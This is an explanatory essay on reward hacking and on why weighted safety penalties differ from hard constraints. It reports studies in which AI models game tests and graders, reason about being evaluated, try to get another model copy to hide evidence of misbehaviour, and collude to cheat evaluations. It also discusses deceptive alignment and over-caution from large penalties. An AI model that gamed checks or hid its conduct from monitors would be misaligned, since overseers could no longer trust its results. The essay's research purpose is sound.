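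Increasing a reward model's size may not, by itself, make it much more robust. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. But *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was built to exploit the scorer. The models preferred the good answer between 68 and 84 percent of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. These models come from different families and were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size as Gao and colleagues' did, but it does reflect the choice most designers have.

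### Language models in the gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. Some of them give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao converted the grids to text and tested four language models on them, with 100 episodes per model in each puzzle (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*). The prompts listed the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards.

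In the puzzle *Absent Supervisor*, the agent loses points for crossing a shortcut tile only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score penalizes the shortcut either way. A safety penalty has the same flaw if it depends on someone recording the harm. In *Boat Race*, which resembles CoastRunners, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps.

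| Model | Absent Supervisor, visible | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, visible | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, the models that earned more visible reward also did better on the hidden score, and the gap between the two scores stayed between about 13 and 17 points. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, worked out the circuit and completed laps. The pattern was reversed in a third puzzle, where an agent that is supposed to water tomatoes can instead make them all look watered. Of the four models, GPT-5-mini had the highest visible reward, at 13.3, and the lowest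 hidden score, at 3.4.

A model can get a good hidden score without understanding the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in a puzzle about whether an agent resists being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and had no comparable gap. After training in Absent Supervisor, the two smallest had hidden scores near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden. The 14-billion runs, which stopped early for lack of budget, reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden. The larger model scored higher on both measures but still took the shortcut. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion models both went back and forth on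 one tile, earning about 22 visible points and almost nothing on the hidden score.

Their explanation is that the models were too competent early in training. A language model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, so training reinforces that behaviour before the model tries the safe route. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and finer feedback on individual steps didn't prevent it.

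### Cheating in tests of stronger models

METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate draws on more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

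| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its record cheating rate, was not much more capable than other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

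Later measurements, from September 2026, show a rise and then a sharp fall. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests on five benchmarks. It counted a violation only where the record contained evidence of a concrete exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect or intended effect on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

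Until the last step, these figures seem to strongly support the claim that capability makes hacking worse. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without one, and the opposite happened only once. At the last step, the trend reverses completely. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because they compared existing runs, which may have differed in whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's past versions, where the reference solution was sometimes available.

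Differences in which tasks the models passed don't fully explain the fall. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both passed, the rate still dropped from 67 to 11 percent. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had violations on 71, so Astra seems to have honestly solved most of the tasks that Sol had exploited, whatever the reason it didn't take the shortcut.

### Studies in which hacking falls

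Other work on coding agents also finds less hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check features separately, but not the tests that check the same features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores.

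This measure doesn't distinguish cheating from unfinished work. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that builds each feature properly and then fails to make them work together also has a gap, and weaker models probably do that more often. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a passing visible score is weaker evidence of real quality when the model is less capable.

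The largest gaps grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. If people give larger tasks to better models, the effect of task size could roughly cancel out the improvement from better models.

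Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for more explicit hacks in *EvilGenie*, such as writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test file. The hacking rate fell as ability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they found no significant trend over time across all developers. They also note that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the models may still hack on harder problems.

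Some evidence supports that. Nine of their problems had tests that rejected valid answers, which made an honest pass difficult or impossible. OpenAI's Codex wrote in the expected answers on four of those nine, but on only one of the other 145. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games with planted loopholes, and most of them hacked more as the games got harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found something similar during training, where cheating began around when the true reward stopped rising or started to drop. It also found less cheating on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, apparently because the hacks were harder too.

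### Loopholes found and intentions understood

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from the scores they use. An honest solution can reach the maximum score on a coding test, so a model good enough to find one gains nothing from cheating except saved effort. When the score is average highway speed, blocking the ramp always scores higher than merging politely, however well the car drives, and a model that is good enough at optimising will find that strategy. The formal results on misspecified scores mostly concern proxies like highway speed, where the highest-scoring policy is a bad one. A combined objective has the same problem whenever some way of avoiding the recorded penalty scores higher than avoiding the harm.

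Understanding what the designers meant is separate from being able to do it. That understanding clearly helps in some cases. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the point of Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies training on preferences without a separate reward model, found that smaller models rely more on crude features such as length, so larger models may learn more of what people actually liked.

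Yet a system can understand an instruction without following it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to keep to the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This would make little sense if it had no idea that anyone would object. What a trained system is pursuing when it does this is a separate question.

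A falling rate of cheating can be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was overt enough to catch, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The drop that Luo and colleagues measured is less open to this doubt than most, because looking up a reference solution leaves a trace in the record of commands. For kinds of cheating that leave no such trace, a low rate could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that monitoring no longer catches it.

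## Whether a trained system maximises its score

The formal results about flawed proxies describe what happens when something maximises them. A trained system need not maximise anything. To get from those results to a worry about a real system trained on R − λP takes an argument in four steps:

1. Training favours behaviour that scores well.
2. The system comes to pursue the score, or something close to it.
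3. It goes on doing so in situations unlike those of training.
4. It therefore treats a penalty as a cost, which it pays when the gain in performance is larger and avoids when it can.

Training favours high-scoring behaviour almost by definition. The other claims are about what the finished system contains, and researchers dispute them. But training alone can cause some of the trouble in the last step, even in a system that pursues no goal.

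### Avoiding a penalty without representing it

The invented warehouse robot example illustrates this with simple arithmetic. Suppose λ is 2, and add a plan C, which is as fast and clumsy as plan B but takes a route where the recorder has no camera.

| Plan | Parcels | Actual breakages | Recorded breakages | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
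| C | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Let the robot's whole policy consist of three stored numbers, one for each plan. The larger a plan's number, the more often the robot picks that plan. *Policy-gradient* methods, a common family of training algorithms, change each number on average in proportion to

p × (score − average score)

where p is the current probability of the plan. If the robot starts by picking each plan a third of the time, its average score is about 6.67. The number for plan A then changes by −0.22, the number for plan B by −0.89 and the number for plan C by +1.11, all multiplied by a small step size. After many such updates the robot almost always picks plan C.

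None of the three numbers represents a breakage, a camera or a penalty. The training program subtracts the penalty outside the robot, yet the robot ends up with the plan that breaks three items a shift and records none of them. Training can also select a plan that incurs a penalty, without the robot weighing that penalty itself. With λ = 1 and no plan C, plan B scores 7 and plan A scores 6, so training selects plan B, with its three recorded breakages.

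Training can reinforce plan C only if the robot tries it. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy usually assume that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, which a robot would not be allowed to do near people. If the owners later put a camera on the route, the robot will keep using that route until further training changes the three numbers. A system that represented the recorder could work out an unfilmed route that it had never tried, and switch routes when the camera moved. A learned interest in the penalty would therefore make the problem wider and let the behaviour adapt to changes, but the problem can exist without it.

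*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the digital organisms that Wilke and others described in 2001. These programs, which evolve by mutation and selection, evolved to drop an unwanted behaviour during evaluations and resume it afterwards. Selection can explain this even if the programs have no concept of a penalty. Ngo and colleagues expect the same pressure in AI training, where penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors catch favours the misbehaviour they miss.

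### Reward as a signal and reward as a target

The best-known objection to the idea that trained systems pursue their score comes from *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. According to a later forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner argues that this idea depends on premises too narrow to apply to more powerful future systems.

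Turner argues that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever processing in the network led up to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the tendencies to spot rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no obvious reason to press it, since training has built its decisions around rubbish. Pressing the button would only train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

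Turner defined a *reward optimizer* as a system that reliably chooses getting reward over finishing the task when it can't do both. He expected reinforcement learning to produce few such systems, and concluded that designers should stop looking for a score that is safe to maximise and instead ask which tendencies each reward strengthens.

The objection relies on a distinction between the objective used in training and any objective the system has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans according to some objective, it is a second optimizer, called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Many networks are not optimizers. Training selects an image classifier for its low error, but the classifier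 does not generally search for ways to lower its error. Similarly, the three-number robot behaves as if it maximised its score, though it does no search and has no objective.

One objection to Turner is that training keeps the policies that score best, and a policy that aims at the score should score best. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies the reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food, friends and love than about how many they leave.

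Ngo and colleagues extend the correlation idea. They expect a system to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Rubbish and bins appear in a few tasks, but every task has some mechanism that delivers the reward. A system trained on thousands of different tasks might therefore learn a goal tied to that mechanism, such as a high number in the supervisor's records, even if every reward was correct.

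Turner also had particular algorithms in mind. The same forum post reports a reply from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. PlaNet, a 2018 agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, is a clear example of a design where this is plausible. At each step it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses a learned model of the reward to estimate each sequence's total reward. It then refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals. If the learned reward includes a penalty, the planner counts that penalty directly when it compares sequences. But it maximises its own estimate of the reward, which may be wrong. Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions about the world could then do harm, since the planner would pursue the wrong target more competently.

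Language models usually have no such planner built in, but they weaken Turner's case in another way. The rubbish robot had no concept of reward when its training began. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek high scores, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are there from the start. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce one by itself. He seems right to object that nobody can settle the matter by definition, so for language models the question is empirical.

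### A different goal that fits the training data

A system that seems to pursue one goal in training may turn out, in a new situation, to have been pursuing another. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

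This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new kind of situation still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimising a different one. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct reward, so its failure differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward.

To test whether the agent had learned to run right or to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. But the training method also trains a second component, the *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a trained system may not have a single learned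 objective.

Langosco and colleagues judge whether a system is pursuing a goal by comparing the probability that its path came from a policy aiming at some goal with the probability that it came from an arbitrary policy. They tried this in a small maze, expressing each probability as a negative logarithm, so that lower means more likely. For an agent that headed to where its goal used to be, the figures were 14.1 for a goal-directed policy and 30 for an arbitrary one. For an agent that got stuck, they were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and a path that looks goal-directed doesn't show that the agent searches through plans.

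Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Varying the training in this way depends on designers noticing that two things always occur together, as the coin and the end of the level did.

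What a system learns from a penalty can also depend on conditions that happened to coincide in training. Suppose three warehouse robots each learned to drive slowly in training, when the recorder filmed every aisle and every parcel was fragile. How each robot drives in an unfilmed aisle or with a sturdy parcel depends on whether it learned to drive slowly in general, only when filmed, or only with fragile parcels.

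| What the robot learned | In training | Recorder off | Unbreakable parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid breaking items | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Avoid recorded breakages | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Drive slowly | Slow | Slow | Slow |

Training scores cannot distinguish the three. Only the robot that avoids recorded breakages behaves as the argument about penalties predicts, and it does so even if every penalty in training was accurate. The robot that learned to drive slowly wastes time on unbreakable parcels, but it is harmless when the recorder fails. Goal misgeneralisation therefore weakens the prediction that a system will keep pursuing its score, but it does not make the system's behaviour safe in general.

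Ngo and colleagues describe another possibility, *deceptive alignment*. A system with some unrelated long-term goal could pursue that goal by scoring well in training, because a high score makes people more likely to deploy the system and training less likely to change its goals. Such a system would respect a penalty only while it expected people to apply it. In training, it would look like any of the three robots.

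### Models that reason about their graders

Recent language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence about what the models take into account. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of its reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. *Metagaming* here means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will catch a workaround.

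Over the course of training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on hard engineering problems. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs the share rose while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

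Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of capabilities training and the release of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. But in a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. OpenAI does not know whether the log test results improved because the model had better motives or because it had stopped writing its metagaming down. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about one in 10,000 conversations with its coding agent Codex.

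A model's reasoning about its grader is weaker evidence that it maximises its score than it may seem. One objection, in the forum discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, is that every input comes from some real process, and any capable model will form a view about what that process is. A better test would be to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

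Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with o3 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint on invented documents. In the first version's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second version's documents, the two preferences were swapped. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

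| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards completion | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded, and greater obedience to documents in general does not fully explain this. When Højmark and colleagues repeated the method with harmless choices of coding style, the effect of conflicts involving the grader grew over training, while the effect of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

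The experiment covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. It also cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means. It does not quite meet Turner's definition either, because a model that breaks its promise gets both the finished task and the reward, while his test requires a choice between them. One transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, a note in the input revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user.

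For a safety penalty, the model's ultimate motive may matter less than this sensitivity. A system that adjusts its conduct to what it expects the grader to record has little reason to avoid harm that it expects to go unrecorded. Højmark and colleagues also relay Anthropic's finding that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward.

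OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

### What rewarded misbehaviour teaches

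Rewarding a model for a particular hack during training can teach it more than that hack. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found that rewarding a model for overt hacks made it misbehave more on prompts unlike those used in training. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that such models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. *Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy. It narrows the gap between what the prompt asks for and what training rewards, but the model can still generalise badly.

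Højmark and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the test files. When the grader's preferred coding style changed, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted its style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The shift was smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. Neither model had seen documents about its particular hack, so the change probably wasn't limited to that hack.

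A model can pay more attention to graders without misbehaving more widely. OpenAI ran some of the Anthropic study's evaluations on o3 and found no misaligned answers, even though metagaming had increased. This may be because successful hacks had been rare in that part of o3's training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model keeps following a rule it has already learned when later training rewards breaking it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to follow a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it further, rewarding it for answering harmful requests when these were rewritten as maths problems.

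In models without the constitution, the share of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60 percent in the same time and had almost caught up by 120 steps. Those that also kept being rewarded for following the constitution on some of the other prompts were at 65 percent after 120 steps. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the slowdown did not come from the rule itself.

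In 92 percent of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, the reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the model without a constitution was 34 percent. The stated reasoning was about the rules, even though the reward had determined the result. Written reasoning may leave out what drives a model, so this can't rule out a hidden interest in the score. But a designer who trains a system to treat harm as forbidden can't assume that the prohibition will still hold after later training that rewards harm. When Khursheed and colleagues reminded the models of their constitution, the rate of harmful answers stayed well above its original level.

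## The penalty weight as a price, and how a constraint differs

A safety penalty lowers the score for each recorded harm but doesn't forbid any. A policy that maximises R − λP accepts a harm whenever the extra performance outweighs the penalty, so the penalty weight λ acts as a price. Designers who mean "never do this" need a different kind of objective. The main alternative is a *constraint*, a limit that a solution must meet however much performance it could gain by breaking it.

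### What the warehouse robot will pay for speed

In the warehouse example, plan A delivers 6 parcels and breaks nothing, while plan B delivers 10 and breaks 3 items, a gain of 4/3 of a parcel per breakage. Plan A scores 6 and plan B scores 10 − 3λ, so the robot picks plan B when λ is below 4/3 and plan A when λ is above it. The owners lose 2 units per breakage, so λ = 2 correctly leads the robot to pick plan A, and it is 2/3 above the threshold.

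That room disappears if the recorder misses some of the breakages. If it catches half of them, plan B has 1.5 recorded breakages on average and scores 10 − 1.5λ. At λ = 2, the robot picks plan B because it scores 7 against plan A's 6. The weight has to exceed 8/3 before the robot goes back to plan A. In general, if the recorder catches a fraction q of the breakages, the robot loses only qλ points on average for each real one. To make that average penalty equal the true value of 2, designers have to set λ to 2/q.

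This correction works only if the designers know q and q is the same everywhere. Suppose the recorder catches nine in ten breakages at the loading dock but one in ten in the back aisles. With λ = 4, the expected penalty for a breakage is 3.6 at the dock and 0.4 in the aisles, so the robot is too careful at the dock and not careful enough in the aisles. Changing λ scales both penalties by the same factor, so it can't correct both.

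A very high λ can make the robot refuse work that would benefit its owners. Suppose plan A breaks one item every ten shifts. It then scores 6 − 0.1λ a shift, while a parked robot scores 0. Above λ = 60 the robot therefore does best by staying parked, although plan A is worth 5.8 units a shift to its owners. The robot also turns down good work at much lower values of λ. At λ = 20 it would refuse an extra parcel with a 6 percent chance of breaking something, because the expected penalty is 1.2 and the parcel adds only 1 to its score. Accepting the parcel would have gained the owners 0.88 units on average.

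False alarms have a similar effect. If the recorder logs one false breakage for every 20 parcels delivered, any weight above 20 makes deliveries a net loss on average, even for a robot that never breaks anything. Raising λ to make up for missed harm also raises the penalty for each false alarm.

### Fines for late parents

Economists think about fines in much the same way. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, summarise deterrence theory as the claim that people offend less when the expected punishment is higher, which implies that a bigger fine can offset a lower chance of getting caught. They tested whether a fine deters at all by studying ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998.

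Parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and the contract specified no consequence for lateness. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

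| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and didn't come back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data aren't enough to choose between them. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, a parent might have feared that a centre would do something drastic, such as expelling the child, and the fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The other is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents who had felt they were imposing on a teacher's kindness now felt they were buying a service, and could buy as much of it as they liked.

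The same researchers found the pattern again in a follow-up with ten centres, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness the most. But when Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues recreated the original study as a survey of online workers in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, the fine reduced how late people expected to be. Survey answers are weak evidence of how parents actually behave, though the field evidence comes from one team and one small fine.

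A maximiser with a fixed objective cannot react as the parents did, because raising λ never increases the recorded harm of the best policy. Suppose policy 1 is best at weight λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher weight λ₂. Then

R₁ − λ₁P₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁P₂ and R₂ − λ₂P₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂P₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₁ − P₂) ≥ 0, so P₂ can't be larger than P₁. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They also point out that the parents were certain to be caught, so the study doesn't show what happens when detection is imperfect.

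If the price explanation is right, parents treated the fine as a maximiser of R − λP treats a penalty, coming late when the convenience was worth more than 10 shekels to them. Lateness increased because they lost whatever had held them back before. A robot trained from scratch has no such restraint to lose. A language model may have picked one up from human writing, but the day-care results can't show whether a numerical penalty would displace it.

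### Stating a limit

A constrained problem keeps R and P apart:

maximise R subject to P ≤ d

where d is the most harm the designers will accept. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the version for agents that act step by step. The agent has several reward functions, one of which sets the goal, while the others restrict which policies it may use.

With d = 0, the warehouse robot has to use plan A no matter how many parcels plan B would deliver, whereas with λ = 2 and no limit, it would switch to plan B if plan B delivered more than 12.

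A limit can lead to a worse result than a penalty. Suppose the owners allow an average of one breakage per shift. The robot then delivers the most parcels, 7.33 per shift on average, by using plan B on a third of its shifts and plan A on the rest. The true value of this mix is 7.33 − 2 = 5.33, less than the 6 that the owners get from plan A alone, because the limit gives the robot no reason to break fewer items than it is allowed to. When a harm has a known price, as a broken parcel does, charging that price works better.

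The case for constraints is strongest when the designers would not give up safety for any gain in performance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, likewise recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They argue that machine-learning engineers too often use fixed penalties for both.

One of their complaints is that designers know the limit they want but have to guess the weight that produces it. Their example is a small network for recognising handwritten digits that was supposed to keep at most half of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5 percent of the connections and a weight of 1 left 25.3 percent. They needed five more complete training runs to find that 0.221 left 50.5 percent, which was close enough. An excessive weight did little visible damage here, since accuracy on the training data stayed above 99.9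 percent throughout. A weight that works for one task may also fail on another, because the right weight depends on the units and scale of both terms.

Their other complaint is about accountability. Lowering λ looks like tuning a technical setting, but an engineer who raises d from 0 to 1 has to state that one breakage per shift is now acceptable, and other people can object to that limit or check whether the robot meets it.

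### A weight that adjusts during training

The most common way to train a system under a constraint is the *Lagrangian method*, which still uses a weighted sum but doesn't fix the weight in advance. It scores the system on

R − λ(P − d)

and after each round of training it replaces λ with

max{0, λ + η(P − d)}

where η is a small positive step size. When recorded harm is above the limit, λ rises and the next round puts more pressure on safety. When harm is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. The designers choose d, and the procedure looks for the price.

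Suppose a robot drives at speed x, its performance is 8x − x², and its average number of breakages is x. The limit is 2 breakages. For a given λ the best speed is (8 − λ)/2. If η is 1 and the robot finds its best speed in every round, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Best speed | Breakages over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

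The excess halves each time, so the robot's speed approaches 2 as λ approaches 4. A fixed weight of 4 would have produced a speed of 2 from the start.

Ramirez and colleagues state the conditions under which this is generally true. The problem must be *convex*, which roughly means that performance does not show increasing returns, harm does not rise at a slowing rate, and any option partway between two available ones is also available. The fixed weight must also equal the *Lagrange multiplier*, the final value of λ in the constrained problem. Then the constrained solution also maximises the weighted sum, and if returns are strictly diminishing, it is the only solution that does. But in practice nobody knows the multiplier beforehand, and problems involving large neural networks are rarely convex.

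Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with the Lagrangian method on an artificial task with 400 points, half in each of two classes. A simple classifier had to sort the points while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70 percent. The researchers tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as step sizes for the Lagrangian method.

| Training method | Average probability of class 0 | Accuracy |
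|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1 | 54% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2.15 | 75% | 74% |
| Fixed weight of 4.6 | 89% | 50% |
| Lagrangian, 15 of 20 step sizes | 70% | 84% |

None of the fixed weights tested hit the target. At a weight of 4.6, the classifier met the requirement comfortably but did no better than guessing, the same kind of over-caution as the parked robot's. The five Lagrangian runs that missed had step sizes too small for λ to grow in time. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a weight that worked, and the successful Lagrangian runs did end with λ at 1.83. A good fixed weight may therefore exist, but the result shows that it can be hard to find.

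### A limit that every fixed weight misses

Sometimes no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give an example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, in which x lies between 0 and π/2 and the aim is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. Here performance R is −cos x and harm P is sin x. As x increases, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the best permitted choice is the largest x within the limit. This is π/6, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is about 0.866.

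A designer who uses a fixed weight c would instead minimise cos x + c sin x. Lower is better in the table.

| Weight c | x = 0 | x = π/6 | x = π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.155 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.366 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.866 | 2 |

For any weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any weight above 1, it is at 0, where the system causes none of the harm the limit allows. At exactly 1, both endpoints are minima. No weight puts the minimum at π/6, the solution to the constrained problem. The Lagrange multiplier for this problem is 0.577, and at that weight π/6 has the worst score in the range.

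This happens because each added unit of harm improves performance more as x increases. A small increase in sin x lowers cos x very little near x = 0, but much more near π/2. If the first unit of harm improves performance enough to outweigh its penalty, every later unit does so by a wider margin, so the system causes either as much harm as it can or none. With diminishing returns it would stop partway, as the robot choosing its speed did.

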